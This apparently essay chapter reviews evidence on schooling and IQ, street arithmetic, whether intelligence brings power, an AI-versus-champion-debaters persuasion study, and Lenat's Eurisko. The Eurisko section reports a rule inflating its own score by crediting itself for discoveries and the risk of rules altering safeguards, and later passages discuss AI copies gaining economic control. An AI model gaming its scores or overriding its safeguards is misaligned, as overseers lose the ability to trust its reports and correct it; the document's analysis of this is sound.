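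Changes in the law provide another kind of natural experiment. Norwegian children once had to attend school for only seven years, from the age of seven. A reform raised this to nine, but municipalities introduced it at different times between 1955 and 1972, so a boy could leave at fourteen in one place but might have to stay until about sixteen in another. The military tested nearly all young men at about nineteen, and *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (Brinch and Galloway, 2012) uses the results of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958.

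They compared the change in scores in places that introduced the reform with the change over the same years in places that didn't. Comparing only the scores themselves could mislead, because the places that moved first may have had higher scores already. Comparing scores before and after the reform could also mislead, because Norwegian scores were rising anyway. Suppose the average rises from 100 to 101 in a municipality that introduces the reform, and from 102 to 102.4 over the same years in one that doesn't. The rise of 0.4 in the second is our best guess at what would have happened in the first without the reform, which leaves 0.6 as the effect.

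Brinch and Galloway's actual estimate of the reform's effect was also 0.6 IQ points. The effect is small because most boys already stayed at school beyond the minimum. The reform added only 0.163 years of schooling per boy, equivalent to about one boy in twelve staying two more years. Dividing 0.603 by 0.163 gives 3.7 IQ points for each additional year. With no correction for who stays in school, men with one more year of schooling scored about 5.1 points higher, so on this estimate most of that difference is an effect of school.

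They repeated the calculation with false reform dates to check that the reforming municipalities had not simply been pulling ahead of the others. A date two years too early gave an "effect" of −0.4 points, and a date two years too late gave almost exactly zero. Neither result was statistically significant. Other reasonable ways of handling trends and the transitional year group gave gains of between 2.4 and 4.7 points per year of school.

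The figure of 3.7 depends on the assumption that the reform worked only by keeping boys at school longer. The reform also replaced a mixture of academic schools and short practical courses with a standard academic curriculum. If the new curriculum helped boys who would have stayed anyway, some of the 0.6 points came from them, and 3.7 is too high.

### One to five points a year

In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined the Norwegian result with others in a meta-analysis of 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. Some studies used birthday cutoffs for starting school, and others used changes in schooling laws. A third group had no natural experiment and compared people who had scored alike on an early test but then received different amounts of education.

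| Method | People | Average age at final test | IQ points per extra year, all tests | Fluid tests | Crystallised tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same early score | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Birthday rule | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

(The 1.9 is a single estimate, and the 1.0 is too imprecise to tell apart from zero.)

These numbers can't simply be multiplied by the length of a school career. Twelve years at 5.2 points would add 62 points, enough for an average person to outscore all but about one in 50,000 people, which is absurd. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suspected that the gains shrink with additional years of school, but they knew of no rigorous study of the question. They also found no study that had checked whether the large gains under the birthday rule last into adulthood. The gains from changes in the law do seem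 to last, since they were no smaller at age 71 than at 18.

The studies that match people on an early score can overstate the effect of education, because a single score is an imperfect measure of ability. Two eleven-year-olds might both score 110, one because she had a bad day and would normally score 115, the other because she was lucky and would normally score 105. The first is more likely to go to university and will probably also score higher at forty, so university will seem to have made the difference. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) makes this objection to the estimate for higher education and arrives at a smaller one. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had acknowledged that matching on an early test probably removes only part of the difference in ability.

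Publication bias is a lesser worry. If journals had been rejecting studies that found no effect, the published average would be too high. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob checked for this in four ways and found few signs of it. The corrected estimates of 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points are still well above zero.

It is harder to decide from these estimates whether school improves general capacity. The category of fluid tests, which supposedly don't depend on outside knowledge, was very wide. It included memory and speed as well as reasoning, and must also have included a good deal of schoolwork, so the gains in that category don't necessarily show that school improves reasoning. Of the 86 estimates under the birthday rule, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob classed 38 as coming from tests of material that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic. Only 19 of the 86 fell outside the fluid category, so at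 least 19 of the "fluid" estimates came from tests of taught material. When they separated the two kinds of test, they found that a year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on taught material and 3.8 points on everything else.

That 3.8 is still a substantial gain on tests whose content schools don't teach directly. Possible reasons include training in abstract thinking and better concentration and self-control. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) suggests that knowledge can help memory and reasoning by giving people better strategies, and that school may demand more of these abilities than a job or unemployment would. A pupil who has learned to rule out wrong answers before guessing will also score higher on a puzzle test, which may or may not help with anything outside the test. IQ predicts how people do at work and how long they live, but in 2018 Ritchie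 and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had directly tested whether the extra points from schooling bring these benefits.

The estimates also offer little support for a loop in which study makes further study more productive. Such a loop should increase the gain per year as a person's education goes on. The table shows the largest gains among young children and the smallest in the studies that cover university, but this comparison is weak because the methods differ so much. In the studies of changes in the law, the estimated gain was about the same whether the extra year came early or late.

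### Swedish conscripts

Carlsson and his colleagues found a natural experiment that separates the two kinds of test much better. Swedish men used to take a set of ability tests before military service, at around eighteen. Each man's test date depended on his date of birth, his parish and when he expected to finish school, but was otherwise close to random. Two men with the same birthday could therefore take the tests several weeks apart, one of them after more days in the classroom. Because some of the extra days fell in holidays or at weekends, the researchers could distinguish the effect of lessons from the effect of getting older.

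*The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues, 2015) found that ten more days of school raised scores on crystallised intelligence tests (synonyms and technical comprehension) by about 1% of a standard deviation, while days outside school had almost no effect. Extra days of school did not change scores on fluid intelligence tests (logic and spatial puzzles), though these scores rose a little with age.

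One per cent of a standard deviation is 0.15 IQ points. If every ten days of school added that much, a school year of 180 days would add 2.7 points on the crystallised tests, in line with the other studies. So the effect is not trivial, and there is no comparable effect on reasoning.

This is the clearest evidence that schools improve only the abilities they teach, but it concerns students near the end of school. After eleven or twelve years of practice at sitting still and following instructions, they will hardly get better at it in ten days. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, applied the birthday method to 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that schooling raised fluid scores as well as crystallised scores and working memory. The two results are compatible if school improves young children's reasoning and later stops doing so,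 or if young children do badly on puzzles for reasons that have little to do with reasoning, such as not understanding what the tester wants, and school fixes this.

### Does the gain run through g?

Ritchie, Bates and Deary asked what pattern of gains would appear if schooling raised g. Every test should then improve in proportion to how strongly it depends on g. Suppose extra schooling raises g by 0.2 standard deviations, and three tests depend on g with weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Their scores should rise by 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08 standard deviations. If they rise by 0.15, 0 and 0.12 instead, no change in g could have produced the pattern, and school must have acted on the first and third tests separately.

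The Scots who had taken the test at eleven, in 1947, took ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other abilities when they were about seventy. Ritchie and colleagues fitted three statistical models to the results, all adjusted for the score at eleven. In the first, education affected the later scores only through g. In the second, it also affected some of them directly. In the third, which fitted best, it had only direct effects. That model linked education to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly to one in which people hear a story and try to remember it. The other three tests all involved holding a short sequence in mind, such as repeating digits backwards.

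The researchers conclude that education improves specific skills and not g. They cite in support a study of schoolchildren by Amy Finn and colleagues, in which the school a child attended affected scores in mathematics and English but not in reasoning, working memory or mental speed. But all three models fitted the Scottish data well by the usual standards, and the margin between them was not large. Half a century had passed since most participants left school, so a gain in g could have faded, and the researchers had only one test from childhood to compare with ten from old age.

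A "specific" improvement can still go beyond book learning. The seven tests on which scores improved with education included one in which people complete a grid of shapes and one in which they copy a pattern with coloured blocks, and neither tests book learning. So even if the best model is right, school did more for these people than teach them facts, though it did not uniformly improve everything g affects. On the mutualism account, g is only an index of abilities that strengthen one another, so there is no separate mechanism for school to act on.

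The schooling studies don't fit the simple version of either view well. School does more than teach facts, but the evidence that it increases the general ability to learn is weak, and the Swedish study counts against such an increase in older pupils.

### The Flynn effect

*Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* reports that IQ scores also rose from one generation to the next for most of the twentieth century, by about three points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in fourteen countries. At that rate, an average person of 1930 would score only 79 by the standards of 2000, lower than about 92% of the later population. The letters and newspapers of 1930 make it hard to believe that half the population had so little general capacity. More schooling may explain part of the rise, and Brinch and Galloway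 credit the Norwegian reform with over a third of it in the cohorts they studied. But scores rose rather little on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge, where book learning should have the most effect. The largest gains came on abstract puzzles with shapes, which psychologists had designed to depend on schooling as little as possible. Sarraf and colleagues explain that these puzzles follow rules, and that people have picked up strategies for dealing with such rules from the culture around them. That would make the gains a sort of knowledge that no school subject covers. The explanation is plausible, and it fits a finding cited by Ritchie and colleagues that scores rose most on the tests least closely related to g. It also means that a high score on a "fluid" test can come partly from having grown up among people who think in diagrams and categories.

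### Arithmetic at the vegetable stall

In all these studies, children who got more schooling did better on tests that are much like schoolwork. By contrast, many children in the markets of poor countries have the skill but not the schooling.

In 1985, Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann published a study of five children, aged nine to fifteen, who sold coconuts, popcorn and other food on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The researchers approached the children as customers and asked what various purchases would cost and how much change to expect. Later they gave each child a formal test, with paper and pencil, using problems based on the same numbers. Some problems were short stories about buying things and others were bare sums.

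| Setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Selling in the street | 98% |
| Word problems in the formal test | 74% |
| Bare sums in the formal test | 37% |

One twelve-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. Asked on the street for the price of four, the child started with the price of three, 105, then added 30 and 5 to get 140. In the formal test, the same child had to multiply 35 by 4 using the school method. The child multiplied four by five to get 20, wrote down the zero and carried the two. The next step was to multiply the three by four and then add the two, but the child added the two first, multiplied the resulting five by four and wrote down 200. No seller would charge 200 for four coconuts at 35 each, but the numbers in the written problem weren't prices, so nothing about the answer looked wrong.

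Five children are a very small sample, although together they answered dozens of questions in each format. The anthropologist Jean Lave collected similar findings about adults, including dairy warehouse workers who made no mistakes when loading orders but averaged 64% on a formal arithmetic test. Still, a few striking cases can't show how common the pattern is, and none of these researchers gave the market problems to people who were good at school mathematics.

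The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo and five colleagues did both in a study that *Nature* published in 2025. According to MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills*, they began with 201 children who worked in markets in Kolkata. A researcher posing as a shopper would ask the price of 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note.

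A seller can work out the bill and the change without writing anything down. If a kilogram of potatoes costs 20 rupees, 200 grams cost 4, so 800 grams cost 20 minus 4, or 16. A kilogram of onions costs 15 and another 400 grams cost 6, which makes 21 for the onions and 37 in total. To find the change from 200 rupees, the seller adds 3 to reach 40, 60 to reach 100, and 100 to reach 200, so the shopper gets 163 back.

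The school version of the same problem is 0.8 × 20 + 1.4 × 15, followed by 200 − 37. The pupil multiplies in columns, places the decimal points, adds the results and then subtracts. To take 7 from 0, the pupil has to borrow from the 2, because the next column is also 0. This leaves 9 in the middle column, and a pupil who treats it as 10 will write 173 instead of 163. Unlike the seller's method, the written method works for numbers of any length, but it gives the pupil fewer chances to notice a mistake.

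The working children in Kolkata got problems like this right 95% to 98% of the time by their second try. Yet on a standard national test, only 32% of them could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54% could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers. A second study, with 400 working children in Delhi, had similar results. Many of these children had been to school. Some still attended, and others had stayed until the seventh or eighth grade.

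The researchers then tried the reverse with 200 pupils from 17 schools in Delhi who did not work in markets. With pencil and paper, as much time as they liked and one chance to correct themselves, 96% of them could solve typical problems. When the researchers set up a pretend market, only 60% could, although they still had paper and unlimited time. A third study, with over 200 children in Delhi, compared the two groups directly:

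| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Market transaction or a question as hard, little time, no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Word problem about buying two vegetables, no aids | about 33% | under 1% |
| Written division and subtraction | 45% | 59% |

Duflo reports that the working children did better when they could use tens as a shortcut. To multiply 43 by 11, for example, they seem to take ten 43s and add one more. Such shortcuts made no difference to the schoolchildren's performance. Banerjee says the schoolchildren "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it".

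There is probably a lot of truth in the complaint that schoolchildren don't understand the arithmetic they are taught, but one could make a similar complaint about the market sellers. Someone who fully understood why 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram costs 21 rupees should be able to do the same sum on paper when it doesn't mention onions. Both groups had methods that worked in the conditions where they had practised them.

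The gap between 85% and 10% also exaggerates the effect of the market setting itself, because the schoolchildren lost their pencils, their time and their familiar setting all at once. In the pretend market, where they kept the pencils and the time, the share who got the answer fell from 96% to 60%. Most could still get the answer there, so much of their trouble in the harder condition must have come from never having learned to calculate in their heads. On the written problems, the groups differed by only 14 percentage points.

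The researchers also didn't choose at random which children would work. Children who are bad at mental arithmetic may give up selling vegetables, or their families may give them other jobs, which would make market work seem to teach arithmetic better than it does. Poverty and missed lessons could explain some of the low marks in written arithmetic. But these differences between the groups don't explain the gap within each group, such as why the same working children were excellent at one kind of arithmetic and poor at another.

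### Why failed transfer does not refute general capacity

Transfer means using what was learned in one setting to do better in another, and psychologists have often found less of it than they hoped. Working memory training, for instance, makes people better at similar memory exercises but does not seem to help them with arithmetic or reasoning. The Indian results are more surprising because school and the market use the same arithmetic.

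These results count against using exam marks as a measure of general intelligence. An examiner who saw only the written test would conclude that many of the Kolkata children could barely subtract, yet the same children gave correct change on purchases with two prices and two odd weights. The examiner would overestimate the Delhi pupils, whose written work does not show how slow they would be behind a stall.

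The sellers' skill, however, is crystallised ability that comes from daily practice at selling vegetables instead of from books, so it would be wrong to call it general capacity and the pupils' skill book learning. The sellers' skill was also fairly narrow. Only about a third of the working children could solve a word problem about a boy buying vegetables, even though it closely resembled their daily work.

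General cognitive capacity is the ability to *learn* across many domains, and it does not require knowledge of one domain to carry over to the next. Both groups of Indian children had learned methods that no chimpanzee has mastered, and there is no reason to think that either group could not learn the other's. To test this, researchers would have to teach written division to the sellers and mental arithmetic to the pupils, and see whether they learned faster than children who had neither skill. When the study came out, the economists were considering new experiments on how to connect the two kinds of mathematics in the classroom.

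The results don't count against g either, because g depends on how people rank, not on their average score. Suppose three sellers solve 10, 9 and 8 problems out of ten at the stall, and 5, 4 and 3 on paper. Each solves five fewer on paper, so their skill transfers poorly. But they rank in the same order in both settings, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.

The failure weakens an assumption that is easy to make in Singularity arguments, that an agent which becomes much better at one intellectual task will also become better at similar ones. Chalmers worried that one capacity might grow without improving the one we care about, and these children show that skill in one way of doing a sum may not carry over to another way of doing the same sum. People overcome this by learning again in the new setting, which can take a child years at a vegetable stall or in school.

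## Leaders, professors and the objection that intelligence is not power

An ability that works in a classroom may fail at a market stall and could be even less useful in politics. Many people object to Singularity arguments on roughly these grounds. They say that the cleverest humans do not run the world and that professors mostly work for people who would get lower exam marks, so a machine cleverer than any professor need not end up in charge of anything either.

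This objection applies to the claim, common among people who worry about an intelligence explosion, that machines would control our future after one, much as we control the future of chimpanzees. It doesn't affect Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, because designing a computer doesn't require political power.

### Nerds, pop stars and mice

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the objection on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they agree that charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars often get further than nerds. But they use "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, which nerds and pop stars both have. In films, the "smart one" has book learning or a talent for chess but, for balance, lacks charm or common sense. Yudkowsky and Soares want the word to cover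 the ability to walk on the Moon, to move a crowd to tears and to aim a rifle.

Part of this is Yudkowsky's 2007 point that charisma resides in the brain. The comparison with mice adds that charming people and clever people share abilities that mice lack. When a charming candidate beats a clever one, both can speak, remember names and guess what voters want to hear. They have nearly everything in common, so small differences decide the election. The success of charming people is therefore no evidence that charm works without those shared abilities.

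However, the reply only explains what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "intelligence", and engineers might build something else. Human brains differ from mouse brains in many ways, some of which help nobody. A machine could be far ahead of us in the abilities that matter for mathematics but behind us in those that matter for dealing with crowds. Whether these abilities come together is a question of fact that a definition can't settle.

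### Patel on authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raises a version of the objection that the example of the mice does not answer. He recalls being asked what intelligence is and saying it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by this definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He considers these leaders clever, but nobody imagines a superintelligent machine as someone with Trump's abilities to a greater degree.

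If intelligence is defined more narrowly, as skill at handling abstract concepts and mentally rotating shapes, it has almost no link with power. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less closely related to this kind of intelligence than to height, and he notes that physicists don't run the world.

Patel thinks power comes mostly from other people. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because they isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. Diplomacy is an odd example, since its players win largely by persuading one another to form alliances, although none of them starts with public support as an elected leader does. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills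 and drives Trump has. But developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong connection between those tasks and power.

Patel does think intelligence makes groups powerful. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having lots of people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with individuals' income but strongly with nations' success, because intelligent people cooperate and save more and their neighbours benefit too. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

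The comparison between nations supports this only weakly. Rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores, so wealth may explain much of the correlation.

The inference about Stalin also fails on the more careful definitions. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's success over a vast number of environments, and the Kremlin is only one of them. Muehlhauser and Salamon divide an agent's success by the resources it uses, and a high office is a resource. Trump lost the power to command the American armed forces on 20 January 2021 and regained it four years later, though his brain presumably changed very little on either day. But this defence strengthens Patel's main point. If so much of a president's power lies outside the president's head, a machine could have a great deal of intelligence and hardly any power.

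### Replies to Patel

One of Patel's readers asked whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Anyone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second accepts that intelligence contributes to power, even if charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks contribute too. That seems right, but Patel could agree, since he denied only that the connection is strong.

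A more troubling reply starts from his own remarks about groups. The reader wrote that a single human on the savannah isn't very powerful but a large enough group is, and that a single AI is already a group because it can copy itself and transfer its memories. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay developed the same idea. Human groups have to combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's authority, but these usually belong to different people, and the politician may have little idea what the physicist could make possible. Thousands of copies of one AI could have both kinds of understanding and pursue the same goals.

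The commenter assumes that the copies share goals, but copies with different instructions could work against one another. A thousand copies also need a thousand times as much computing power as one, and somebody owns those computers. Still, the reply makes Patel's forecast much less reassuring. If automated firms outcompete all the others, people could lose control of most of the economy even if no single machine is a genius.

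### What leaders scored at eighteen

The objection begins with a factual claim about people, which researchers have tested. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge and colleagues, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many samples. If both traits follow a bell curve, the higher figure means that the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be the better leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger when other people judged the leader's intelligence than when a paper test measured it. Appearing intelligent may help people lead, or others may assume that leaders are intelligent.

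Sweden has records of people with more power. Nearly all Swedish men used to take the conscript tests from Carlsson and colleagues' study of schooling. They took them before they had any of this power, so it can't have raised their scores. A psychologist also interviewed the men to assess traits such as emotional stability and social maturity. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the scores of 1.3 million men with company records, and Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, did something similar for politicians. The table gives the percentage of men who scored lower than a typical leader of each kind.

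| | Cognitive test | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of large companies | 83% | 92% |
| Members of parliament | 80% | 81% |
| Mayors | 75% | 76% |

(A large company had assets of at least $1.3 billion. The first row describes the median executive. The other rows convert averages into percentages by assuming a bell curve, and their interview scores cover only men who did at least moderately well on the cognitive test, so the second column is not quite comparable between rows.)

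Cognitive scores don't follow influence exactly. Dal Bó and colleagues found that doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the professions they compared. Academic economists and political scientists came next, slightly ahead of the mayors, but had some of the lowest leadership scores. Among politicians, members of parliament had higher cognitive scores than mayors, although Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

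But Swedish leaders were clearly cleverer than average, and family background explains only part of this. Elected politicians outscored their own brothers on the cognitive test, and that gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

A trait can make power much more likely and still be a poor guide to who will get it. The median large-company executive scored higher on the cognitive test than 83% of all men, so a man in the top 17% was about five times as likely as other men to run a large company. Adams and colleagues also combined the cognitive score, the interview score and height, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. The median large-company executive was ahead of 95% of men on this combined measure, so a man in the top 5% was 19 times as likely as the rest to get such a job. However, the top 5% contained more than 60,000 men,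 and the study's figures imply only about 140 chief executives of large companies, so nearly all of those men did something else.

Adams and colleagues conclude that favourable traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. For cognitive ability, "necessary" is too strong, because 31% of the large-company executives scored within the bottom three-quarters of the population. The traits explained only about a tenth of the executives' pay premium. Patel's guess about height doesn't fit these men, since the median executive was taller than 74% of the population and had a higher cognitive score than 83%. But he was talking about extreme power, and there are too few presidents and dictators to calculate a reliable correlation.

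The evidence is mixed on whether ability continues to matter among the highest earners. Marginal Revolution's *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (2023) describes a study of 59,000 Swedish men in which ability levelled off at the top. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, instead found in preliminary Finnish data that average ability rose ever more steeply near the top.

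All these figures describe small differences between people. They refute the idea that cleverness is useless for gaining power, but support the more modest claim that a little extra cleverness seldom brings much of it. We can't infer from them what would happen if the difference were as large as the one between humans and mice.

### Mistakes that clever people share

Intelligence tests may also miss some of what makes people effective. In *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), Keith Stanovich and Richard West compared how university students with higher and lower SAT scores did on problems designed to expose errors of judgement. In a standard example, a disease threatens 600 people. Some participants hear that a treatment will save 200 of them, and others hear that 400 will die if doctors use it. The outcome is the same, but people like the treatment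 better when they hear about the survivors.

When each student saw only one version of a problem, high scorers were about as easily swayed by the wording as low scorers. Ability made equally little difference to anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it, and to the tendency to keep spending on something because of money already spent. It did help with some problems, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe. Stanovich and West suggest that ability helps people overrule an intuition once they notice that it conflicts with a rule, and a student who sees only one description of the disease has no such conflict to notice.

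University students have a fairly narrow range of test scores, which tends to hide correlations, so the biases might correlate more strongly with ability in the whole population. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who expects all the abilities covered by the broad meaning to improve together. Good judgement surely belongs in "everything that separates humans from mice", but people can score higher on tests without being much better at abandoning a bad investment.

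### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is the ability people most often say clever people lack, and researchers have now compared AI directly with humans who are very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader by text message and then rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or one of several commercial AI models, which had instructions to persuade by providing information. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

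The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The best persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

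| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. No human persuader had an individual estimate above the AI's average.

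The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it could write. The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds a message, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in less than a second. When the experimenters held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across the groups of persuaders the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The experimenters didn't assign the number of claims at random, and their limit changed length and speed together, so we can't be certain that the claims themselves made the difference.

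If they did, the winning method was to know a great many things and say them quickly, which is close to a caricature of book learning. In most conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and this worked no better. The AI's inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as its accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

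In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

So at least one kind of persuasion is a cognitive skill that machines can have, and they can use it without a face or a reputation. This counts against Patel's suggestion that the abilities developers currently give AI have little to do with power. It also supports the reply about copies. A canvasser who talked eight hours a day, every day, would need about 80 years to hold a million conversations of 14 minutes, the median length in the first three experiments. A thousand copies of an AI could hold them in ten days.

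However, a million people would have to be willing to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they note that limited attention and restricted access to messaging platforms would make such conversations harder to arrange elsewhere. Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling to 1.9 points when they contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

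Changing someone's opinion about a policy is also much less than getting them to obey. The participants didn't give the AI an office or authority over anyone, which are the things Patel thinks matter most. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the power might go to the people who can afford the most persuasive systems, or to the companies that decide which positions those systems argue for. Humans could therefore gain the influence even if machines won most of the arguments.

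### Whether the broad meaning rules anything out

Whenever somebody names a cause of success other than intelligence, a defender of the broad meaning can answer that it is also in the brain. If every cause of success counted as intelligence, "more intelligent machines would be more successful" would be true by definition and useless as a forecast, and Hanson's complaint about "betterness" would be justified.

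But some causes of power lie outside the brain of the person who has it. Mary, Queen of Scots inherited her throne when she was six days old, and adults had to govern for her. A sensible definition of intelligence can therefore leave out titles, money and other people's trust, and count only the abilities an agent keeps when its position changes.

Claims about intelligence in this sense could turn out to be false. Suppose we gave two agents the same money, allies and information, and compared how many of their goals they achieved from many different starting positions. If one agent usually achieved more, that would be evidence of greater general capacity. If the winner changed with every new position, we would have found only separate talents. The persuasion experiments were a small test of this kind, because every persuader faced strangers in the same sort of chat window. Their results depended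 heavily on what was held equal, since the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when it had to write at their speed.

Anyone who uses the word this way needs a separate argument that a capable machine would also acquire money, office or trust. For recursive self-improvement, it may need little of these. It would need computers and permission to use them, and a company that wanted a better AI system would have good reason to supply both. Scientists on the Manhattan Project were able to build the atomic bomb without having authority over its use. In July 1945, seventy of them signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender on terms made public, but the petition had no effect.

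## Eurisko and Cyc

By 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had written Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and could apply them to its own rules. He ran it overnight on the machines in his office. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. By then Lenat had long since moved on from trying to give a machine a method for finding things out to trying to give it a vast number of things that people already knew. His later project, Cyc, was a store of everyday knowledge that people typed in by hand, and he worked on it until his death in 2023.

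### Rules that rewrite rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program Lenat wrote for his 1976 doctorate. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". By altering and combining concepts, it reached numbers, multiplication and the primes, and then Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, its progress slowed. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that the rules he had written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He wanted a program that could find new rules the way AM had found new concepts.

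In Eurisko, a rule is the same kind of object as a concept. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes each as a record with labelled slots, including one called Worth that holds a score from 0 to 1,000. The program chooses a topic, takes the most promising task on that topic's list, runs the rules that seem relevant and records how they did. A rule about operations in general can apply to multiplication or to another rule.

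Lenat traced a rule called H12 through one cycle. H12 had succeeded many times, and another rule called for generalising any operation with such a record, so the program added "generalise H12" to its task list. When the program reached that task, a third rule changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's opening test to OR. For example, if a rule applies when an operation is slow *and* the program often uses it, the same change would make it apply to every slow operation and every common one. The new version of H12 passed its opening test much more often, but it passed the stricter test that came next no more often than before, and it ran no faster.

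Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a condition, another was never to generalise an opening test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Rules drawn from one failure are usually too broad, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

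This is recursive self-improvement, since the next round of rule-writing would go slightly better. But the cycle produced only a warning against a couple of bad edits.

The scores could also go wrong. H59, an early rule that Eurisko invented, shot up to a Worth of 999, and Lenat eagerly examined it to find out why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Because rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, a rule could have altered any safeguard too, so Lenat had to set aside a small protected part that no rule could change. Another rule called for deleting every machine-written rule, but fortunately it was one of the first to be deleted.

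Eurisko could also edit some of its own code. It found that EQ, a fast equality test in the programming language Lisp, can often replace a slower one called EQUAL, and it made that change in itself. A few of these edits helped, but most introduced bugs. Edits to the code that controlled the whole process always introduced bugs.

### Two tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was at Traveller, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship has about fifty features, with about ten choices for each, so there are around 10⁵⁰ ways to build one ship, too many for anyone to search, and a fleet may have up to a hundred ships.

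Lenat typed in 146 concepts, including weapons, armour and damage, along with a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, fought a simulated battle and tried to infer a rule from how the winner differed from the loser. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing. The changes were random at first, but later Eurisko used its own rules to choose them. The most general of these rules was that the right choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it.

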